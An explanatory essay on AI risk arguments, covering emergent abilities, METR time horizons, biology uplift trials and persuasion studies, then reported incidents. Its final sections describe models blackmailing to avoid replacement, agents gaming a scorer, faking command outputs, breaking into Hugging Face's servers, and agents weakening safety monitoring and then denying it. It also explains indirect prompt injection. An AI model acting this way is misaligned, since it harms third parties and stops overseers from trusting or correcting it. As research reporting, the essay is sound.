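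LeCun partly concedes this. On the same day in Seoul, he called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI only replays human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). That exception is large because hacking and AI research, two of the abilities on Bostrom's list that would matter most in a takeover, both depend heavily on software.

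### A thousand experiments on emergent abilities

Another sceptical argument came from experiments. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. Nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models, so people worried that the next, larger model might have a dangerous one.

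Sheng Lu and colleagues offered a less alarming explanation at a leading language-processing conference in 2024. They attributed the apparently emergent abilities mainly to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Bonial and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A base model picks up the rule, which is to add the two numbers and then add one, and answers 12.

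Lu and colleagues ran about 1,000 experiments comparing base models with "instruction-tuned" models, which have had further training on following written requests. One of the puzzles of this kind, from a standard collection of tests, concerns five books on a shelf:

- The red book is to the right of the grey one.
- The black book is to the left of the blue one, and the blue one is to the left of the grey one.
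- The purple book is second from the right.

The order must be black, blue, grey, purple, red, so the black book is leftmost. Base models failed on tasks like this when given only the question, but could solve them after seeing some worked examples. Instruction-tuned models could solve tasks without examples, and these tasks overlapped heavily with the ones base models solved with examples. Lu and colleagues inferred that both kinds of model were using in-context learning, and that instruction tuning let a plain request trigger it.

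An overlap does not prove a shared mechanism, but other evidence also suggests one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers continued a model's training in a new language. An abrupt switch could almost eliminate in-context learning within the first 2,000 training steps. The model still learned the new language, but the abilities that would normally have emerged later did not appear.

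The University of Bath (2024), where one of the researchers worked, announced that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they cannot acquire new skills without explicit instruction. It called them "inherently controllable, predictable and safe", though it accepted that people could misuse them. Iryna Gurevych, who led the research, was more careful in the same announcement, saying that the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence did not support the supposed emergence of complex thinking skills linked to particular threats.

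The university's conclusion does not follow from the experiments, which may explain how a model performs a task but do not show a limit on which tasks future models could perform. Lu and colleagues themselves think that in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, until a model can suddenly solve a task that smaller ones could not. Needing instructions does not make a model safe either, because someone can give it a harmful instruction, or a harmless one that takes hundreds of unsupervised steps to carry out.

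The study also came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained through large-scale reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about later models of that kind, and none about agents built on them. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, the Bath researcher who told the press that the fear was unfounded, also wrote *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* with two others. The paper's October 2026 revision restricts its claims to text-only models. It excludes agents and systems with tools because stored information, feedback and explicit computation can substantially change what a model can do.

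### Predicting people means modelling them

A model can learn a lot about agents just by predicting text. Suppose a landlord and a tenant are arguing by email about unpaid rent, and a model has to predict the tenant's next message. Knowing common phrases will help a little, but the model will do much better if it can represent what the tenant wants and knows, and how the tenant tends to react to threats. People with goals wrote most of the text on the internet, so training on it rewards a model for representing goals and the ways people pursue them.

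The pseudonymous writer janus developed this idea in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which calls the model a simulator and the characters whose words it produces "simulacra". A simulator can produce a saint or a swindler without having the aims of either, much as the laws of physics govern people without sharing their intentions. Janus argued that a model trained only to predict could imitate agents with any goal, at any level of skill up to its own.

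Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues broadly agree with this view in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They compare a language model to a program that predicts what a camera will show next. The camera stands for the whole process by which events in the world lead people to write text and developers collect it. A good predictor has to represent the world the camera records as well as the images. They doubt that a highly capable model could represent only the author of a text, because what people write depends on their surroundings and on other people.

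This makes a predictor useful for much more than finishing sentences. Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving a model a description of a researcher starting a project, then asking it to describe the outcome a year later. To predict the outcome well, the model has to work out what the researcher would have done during that year. This way, a user could get the results of a long plan from a system that has no plan of its own.

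If a prompt calls for work that no human could do, the most likely author may be an advanced AI, and a model trained to predict text may then predict what that AI would write, including anything deceptive or hostile. Hubinger and colleagues point out that nobody should trust a person who was doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, and that nobody should trust a human-level AI doing the same.

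They assume that a pure predictor is "myopic", meaning that it makes each output as accurate as possible without trying to make later predictions easier. It would therefore have no reason to issue the self-fulfilling forecasts that an oracle might. Nor would it take over the world's computers to improve its predictions, unless it was predicting an agent that would. They do not assume that real models are like this. They say a language model might, for example, be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a simulator of different people or a deceptive agent seeking power. They think prediction is the easiest goal to instil reliably because it is simple.

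### How text becomes action

A base model is an awkward assistant because it may follow a user's question with more questions, as an exam paper would. Post-training fixes this and also changes what earns a good score. During prediction training, the model scores well when it gives a high probability to whatever the author wrote next, even if the author was wrong. When developers use reinforcement learning to teach programming, the model writes a complete solution, the developers' software tests it, and training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely.

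Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a hard problem, and only the four in which it checks its own work succeed. Training on those four will make checking more common, even if few of the people who wrote the model's original training text checked their work. Repeated over many problems, this can make the model better at solving them than most of those people. Hubinger and colleagues think a model that writes out its reasoning step by step still fits their picture of a predictor. They are less sure about models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

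The model still only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a program that treats some of the text as commands, carries them out and returns the results to the model. Suppose a teacher asks such an agent to fix a short script that averages pupils' marks but sometimes crashes.

| Step | What the model writes | What the surrounding program does | Result it sends back |
|---|---|---|---|
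| 1 | A command to run the tests | Runs them | 11 passed, 1 failed: division by zero on line 4 |
| 2 | A command to show line 4 | Opens the file | The line, which divides the total by the number of pupils |
| 3 | A new line 4 that reports "no marks" for an empty class | Saves the change | Confirmation |
| 4 | The command to run the tests again | Runs them | 12 passed |
| 5 | A message telling the teacher what was wrong | Displays it and stops | None |

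At each step, the model receives the whole record so far and continues it, so the record serves as its memory. In the second step, the model outputs a request for line 4 because the first result mentioned it. If the tests had failed again, the model could have used the new error to attempt another repair. Nobody has to write out these steps in advance, and the same loop would work if the commands searched a network for weak passwords.

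Bonial and colleagues argue that in-context learning can never give a model agency, because what the model does is limited to what the user put in the prompt. That reasonably describes a single exchange with a chatbot, but in the loop most of the new input comes from the computer, and the user may supply only the first sentence. So the third premise, though true of the model by itself, is false of the system that contains it.

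### How long are the tasks that agents can complete?

An agent that can repair one line may still fail at a project that takes a week, because errors accumulate and the agent may lose track of its plan. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress on longer tasks with what it calls the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives each model tools and a loop like the one above, has it attempt the same tasks several times, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

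P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 per cent. If h is four hours and b is 1, the chance is 80 per cent on a one-hour task and 20 per cent on a 16-hour task.

The next table combines figures from METR, an emptysqua.re review of METR's method, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

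| Model | Release | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published in November 2026. Faisal reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, and at that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a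 working week is near the top of that range, although METR had since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests.

The direction of the trend is much more certain than the individual figures. Cotra gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and in May METR warned that its tests at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR (2026) also found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve would lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

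The doublings also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

An agent with a horizon of one week can't necessarily do any job for a week, because real work is messier than METR's standard tasks. Those tasks have clear instructions and a result that software can check, and they suit a newcomer who knows nothing about the wider project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of research task that their models complete 80 per cent of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were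 33 times as long as the estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. This is a serious objection to forecasts that read the chart as a measure of ordinary work. It is a weaker objection to fears about hacking, where success is often easy to check, for example by trying a stolen password.

### Do language models only repeat their training data?

Researchers had evidence against the simplest version of the parrot theory well before 2026. Bonial and colleagues describe a test that used an invented phrase, "winking at pringles". Models were given one definition, that it means indulging in frivolity, and could then interpret new sentences that used it. Other experiments showed that models can continue patterns of random tokens that they could not have memorised.

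Bonial and colleagues think these successes still depend on the training data. Models are worse at continuing random patterns made of tokens that were rare in training. They also do worse on unfamiliar versions of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base nine, where 7 + 5 is written as 13 (one nine and three ones). Bonial and colleagues conclude that a model extrapolates from its training data and that the prompt determines which parts it draws on. They think it can understand an idea but cannot apply it to a truly new kind of problem.

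Recent results are hard to reconcile with that limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. It scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out without instructions. The solutions to the open problems could not have been in the training data, because nobody had found them. The games are a good test of whether a system can handle something new, since remembering other games is of limited use.

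A defender of Bonial and colleagues could say that the model still combined methods it had learned from people. It probably did, but so do most human mathematicians, and a new combination of known methods can be used to break into a computer as well as to prove a theorem. The defender could also point out that GPT-6 Astra has had extensive reinforcement learning, while Bonial and colleagues' theory is mainly about what models gain from predicting text. In that case, the theory may describe base models well but be a poor guide to what developers can turn them into.

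### Goals, behaviour and generality

People often treat several questions as one when they argue about whether a language model is "really" an agent. A person can doubt that a base model has goals, accept that a finished system acts as though it has some, and remain unsure whether language models will ever be fully general.

A base model probably has few goals of its own, or none, because prediction training doesn't reward it for the effects its text has on the world. This is the best evidence for the sceptics, but few users encounter a model at this stage of development.

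The finished system often behaves as if it had a goal. The agent in the teacher's example ran a test, found the fault, made a change and checked that the change had worked. Bonial and colleagues warn against seeing intentions in such behaviour, because a prompt can call up patterns from the training data that merely look strategic. They may be right about the inner workings, but an agent that imitates the pursuit of a harmful goal well enough will still cause the harm. The source of the behaviour matters more for prevention, because changing the prompt should remove a goal that came from the prompt but may not remove a habit that came from reinforcement learning.

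Whether language models will become fully general is still open. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly on tasks that call for judgement in METR's November tests. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff found useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America links this weakness to training, since reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

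These results give LeCun's doubts about generality some support. Poor judgement would also handicap an agent in a conflict with people, where it would have to choose a strategy without a test of whether the strategy was good. But a system does not need every human ability to be dangerous, and today's models are strongest in fields that matter a great deal for escaping control. LeCun's own programme gives little reason to think that general agents are impossible. A world model that predicts the results of its actions would supply much of what LeCun says language models lack, and a developer could connect it to a language model.

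## How much harm can text do by itself?

A chatbot with no tools can affect the world only through the people who read its answers. It might still contribute to a catastrophe by giving an attacker knowledge they lacked, or by talking people into something they would otherwise refuse to do. The risk depends on how much its answers change people's abilities and choices.

### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

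In February 2019, OpenAI decided not to release its new language model, GPT-2, because it feared people would misuse the text the model generated. GPT-2 had learned to predict the next word from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the feared misuses: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or fake posts on social media, spam and phishing. Most of these work only if a human reader believes the text. None of them is catastrophic, and OpenAI did not describe them that way.

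OpenAI released a much smaller version of GPT-2 immediately and three larger ones over the next nine months, to give others time to study the models and discuss the risks. The digital-rights group EFF thought the company had handled the release badly and objected that it had hinted at dangers without backing them up. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), an article on the fast.ai website, made the case for release because few people had argued that side carefully, though its writer did not claim to know the right answer. Some researchers followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI noted in a six-month follow-up that a group at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built a similar model, GROVER, and withheld its largest versions.

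When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version's, so there seemed little point in holding the full model back any longer. But misuse was possible, because another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

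This does not show that text models are harmless, because GPT-2 was unreliable. It produced a reasonable passage only about half the time on familiar subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. It did worse on technical subjects, so although it could imitate a news story, it could not have taught anyone virology. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models became more reliable.

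### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Today's models know far more biology than earlier ones. People fear that one could help someone make a pathogen, which could then spread on its own. But someone with good instructions can still fail at practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested how much chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory.

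They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of this kind of work. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading chatbots of mid-2025, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants spent four hours each weekday in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

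The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 chatbot users (5.2 per cent) completed them, as did five of the 76 others (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

There were some signs of a smaller benefit. Of the chatbot users, 68.8 per cent succeeded at keeping cells alive, against 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. Chatbot users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so there may be no benefit at all.

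The chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. People who used chatbots more did not do better. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 per cent without chatbots and 40 per cent with them, or about 14 and 31 successes. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year old, and the participants were beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result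 as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

Chatbots seem to help much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two studies and suggests that models may add much more to digital analysis than to laboratory work. It also cites evidence that leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live human virus. Accurate guidance would remove one obstacle, but the trial shows that a beginner would still face many others.

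### Newer models and more skilled users

The same advice may help a trained group much more. As an invented example, suppose a project has five steps and a model's advice raises the chance of success at the hardest one from 10 to 80 per cent.

| Who tries | Chance of success at each of the other four steps | Whole project without advice | Whole project with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice | 10% | 0.001% | 0.008% |
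| A trained group | 90% | 6.6% | 52% |

The advice makes both of them eight times as likely to succeed, but the novice will still almost certainly fail. A trial with novices could therefore find no measurable benefit from a model that would be very dangerous if a trained group used it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise says that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

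AI companies use thresholds that reflect this difference. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main obstacle to developing a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic treated its Mythos 5 model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos 5.1, with some uncertainty.

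OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports mixed results. When asked to find errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, the model scored 48 per cent, above the 80th percentile of 36 per cent among 12 experts with doctorates. But it fell short of OpenAI's provisional marks on four tests for "Critical", the company's highest level of biological risk. On one of these, predicting how mutations change the activity of a human protein, it scored 0.40 against a mark of 0.60. The model could run code in at least some of these tests, so they measure more than the value of its text.

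These judgments are partly precautionary. OpenAI applied its "High" biology safeguards to ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, without definitive evidence that it gave meaningful help. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such precautions do not show that a novice using these models would succeed.

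Outsiders have trouble checking the judgments. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted how much Anthropic's conclusion depended on tests that need a lot of human work. Evidence from other developers can be thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection concluded that neither model offered material help. But the sample was small, one participant's result was very different from the rest, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

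Filtering out dangerous questions is difficult too, because a drug researcher may need to ask the same questions as an attacker. Anthropic says sophisticated attackers know how to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. Such a state already has laboratories and trained staff, so a model that supplied one missing piece of expertise could help it a great deal.

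The best direct evidence suggests that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave novices at most modest help. The case that expert advice from AI could lead to a catastrophe depends mainly on newer models and more capable users. The public evidence about these consists largely of written tests and companies' own judgments, which is enough to justify safeguards but not to estimate how likely an attack is.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

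A text model might also influence what people want to do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The positions covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

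On average, the models moved people 9.4 points towards the position they argued for, compared with a control group. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remained.

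Personal information about the user added less than half a point on average. Making a model ten times larger added about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that probably differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A small model that anyone can download matched or beat one of those versions after extra training for persuasion. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not be enough to keep persuasive AI from people who would misuse it.

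The most persuasive strategy was to present a lot of facts and evidence, but the more persuasive models were often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 per cent. However, false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

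*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The human persuaders could win cash prizes, and the debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare. The table gives the average change in opinion compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

| Persuader | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
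| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The new experiments also supported the earlier finding about information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners were bad at spotting falsehoods, since whether they felt lied to was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were wrong.

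Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From changed opinions to a catastrophe

A shift of a few points on a survey scale is far from mass death or a permanent loss of human control. The participants were paid volunteers, and the later conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A campaign would have to get people to take part. If 2 per cent of a population had such a conversation and each person moved 13 points, the population's average opinion would move by about a quarter of a point. Months later, less than a twentieth of a point would remain. For a larger or more lasting effect, the campaign would have to reach many more people or talk to them repeatedly, while its opponents used AI to argue the other side.

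The people it reached would also have to act. AI can change behaviour to some extent. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus they could donate to charity, AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers increased it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 paper, also found that AI had sizeable effects on signing real petitions and giving money. But it found no correlation between AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour, so a chatbot's success at changing opinions is a poor guide to what people will do. Giving away part of a small bonus is also very different from committing a serious crime or obeying an order to start a war.

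A more worrying possibility is that persuasion works on a few people with unusual power or access. A laboratory worker could provide dangerous material, or an engineer could switch off a safeguard. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that an AI with bad aims might influence the people who audit it. An average over thousands of volunteers is weak evidence about this risk, because an attacker might need to convince only one person and could choose whom to approach. But that person would usually have more to lose than a survey participant, and might have colleagues who would notice.

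Persuasion could also help a government or company gain lasting power. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if everyone relied on the same few models, their developers could decide which positions the models argued for. That would seriously threaten democracy. To make their power permanent, the developers or their allies would also have to overcome courts, elections, rival media and people who refused to comply, and for some of that they would need force as well as persuasion.

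In all these experiments, a researcher told the model what to argue for. Outside the laboratory, a campaigner, swindler or government would usually do the same, which makes this kind of persuasion a form of misuse. The experiments did not test whether a model would push people towards a goal of its own.

### Is text an action?

The third premise of the argument for fearing general agents is that a text-only system does not act. Whether that keeps anyone safe depends on who or what reads the text.

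The premise that text does no harm by itself holds when the text only informs a person. A chatbot can explain a laboratory procedure, but nothing happens until somebody decides to try it. The explanation can still help cause what that person does, as a textbook's can, and unlike a textbook, the chatbot can answer questions about what went wrong. The premise therefore rules out a takeover by a model that only gives information, but not people's misuse of that information.

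The premise is weaker when the text persuades. People commit fraud and incitement with words alone, and the law treats both as acts. A persuasive chatbot might supply part of the motive for an attack as well as the knowledge. Still, the reader has to choose whether to act, and can refuse, ask someone else or reconsider later. So the premise holds in a limited sense, but the reader's choice gives less protection if the reader is isolated, trusts the chatbot completely or has to decide at once.

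Text can cause harm directly when a machine executes it, because nobody has to judge whether a command is a good idea before it runs. A surrounding program can turn a language model into an agent this way, by executing the commands the model writes. Even if the developer has given the model no tools, a programmer may copy code from a chatbot and run it without reading it.

Agents can also act on instructions written in ordinary prose. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them as though they came from its user. A chatbot with no tools could write those instructions, and another company's agent could carry them out before any person had seen them. In one set of OpenAI's automated tests, the share of such attacks that its models resisted rose from 96.23 per cent to 99.79 per cent with GPT-6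 Astra, so about one in 480 still succeeded. But an attacker can post the same text in thousands of places, and the harm from each success depends on what the agent has permission to do.

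## What AI agents have done in tests and in the world

Until 2026, most of the evidence that agents are more dangerous than chatbots came from situations that researchers had invented. Then agents broke into real companies' computers during tests run by the agents' developers. Real incidents are better evidence, but most of these began as hacking exercises with some safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary customer's agent misbehaves.

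### Blackmail in an invented office

In the best-known of the earlier experiments, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models from several companies a harmless business goal and access to email at an invented firm. In one scenario, the model read that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, although nobody had suggested it.

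Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. The researchers had given the model few milder options and had put the affair close to the news that the model would be replaced. The setup resembled a thriller, and a model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply have continued the story.

When researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real, it used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it decided the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it decided it was a test. This counts against the idea that the models were playing along with an obvious test. The study showed that a model could choose to harm someone to achieve a goal. But it could not show that a model would do so in a situation nobody had designed to tempt it, and Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use.

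### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. Each task names a software weakness that the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden string of data called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. Its technical report on the incident confirms that they got round controls intended to keep them off the internet.

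The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other.

Many of the agents had an impossible task. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the weakness the task names. On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them and asked for help. More than 50 agents were posting messages within a few hours, and about 1,200 had done so by 13 July.

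The agents developed a universal cheat in only four hours, according to Redwood researcher Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so an agent could produce the right answer without doing the task. But a paper they had read about ExploitGym led them to expect a scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the flag in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have submitted their flags for full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected.

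The agents organised this work on a large scale. One agent with a big computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Others set up personal mailboxes, rules for vetoing each other's plans and eventually cryptographic signatures to prevent impersonation. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing. One agent could run an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it chose to proceed.

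The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to read files on one of the company's servers. By the afternoon, another could run its own code there. About 700 agents eventually took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. By the next morning, they had reached private code and database records.

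*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* counts about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent" and had not intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI had switched off Sol's filters against hacking for the test, and METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

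### Why the agents joined the attack

The evidence about motives comes from the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. METR used AI to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that most gave several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
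| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of them were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30 were mainly trying to find solutions or records. This changes the usual account of the incident, such as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions. Studying the scorer in order to fool it is more worrying than ordinary cheating such as stealing answers, because developers rely on automatic scoring to train and test their models.

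Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what the agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher to ask for data access because it regarded this as social engineering, although the same agent had found the first way into Hugging Face's server. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a person what was going on, and none of those agents did.

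The agents also learned to fake the recorded results of their commands. At least 96 transcripts contain such fakes, though all those that METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents reasoned about deceiving the scorer and getting past automatic security checks, and only rarely about hiding from people. But one agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description.

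The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, agreed on a fixed list of questions and could remove confidential details, although METR says it noted every removal that affected its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They also had more text than they could read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

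Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation* on LessWrong objected to these terms. One argued that no other industry would call the report independent. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to see more data. The limits weaken METR's negative findings more than its positive ones. Nobody disputes that the agents sent the messages and entered Hugging Face's systems, but a reviewer inclined to sympathise could easily have missed a few cases of subtle deception.

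### Other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

There were other incidents. OpenAI told a security conference that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and that they continued to break into the company's own systems after 13 July. *Fortune* reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. The Australian government learned in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor.

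Later in October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI thought the agents might merely have been too persistent, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Neither case caused damage on the scale of the Hugging Face attack. But if an agent can weaken the monitoring, a company that relies on it may not notice that it is losing control of the agent.

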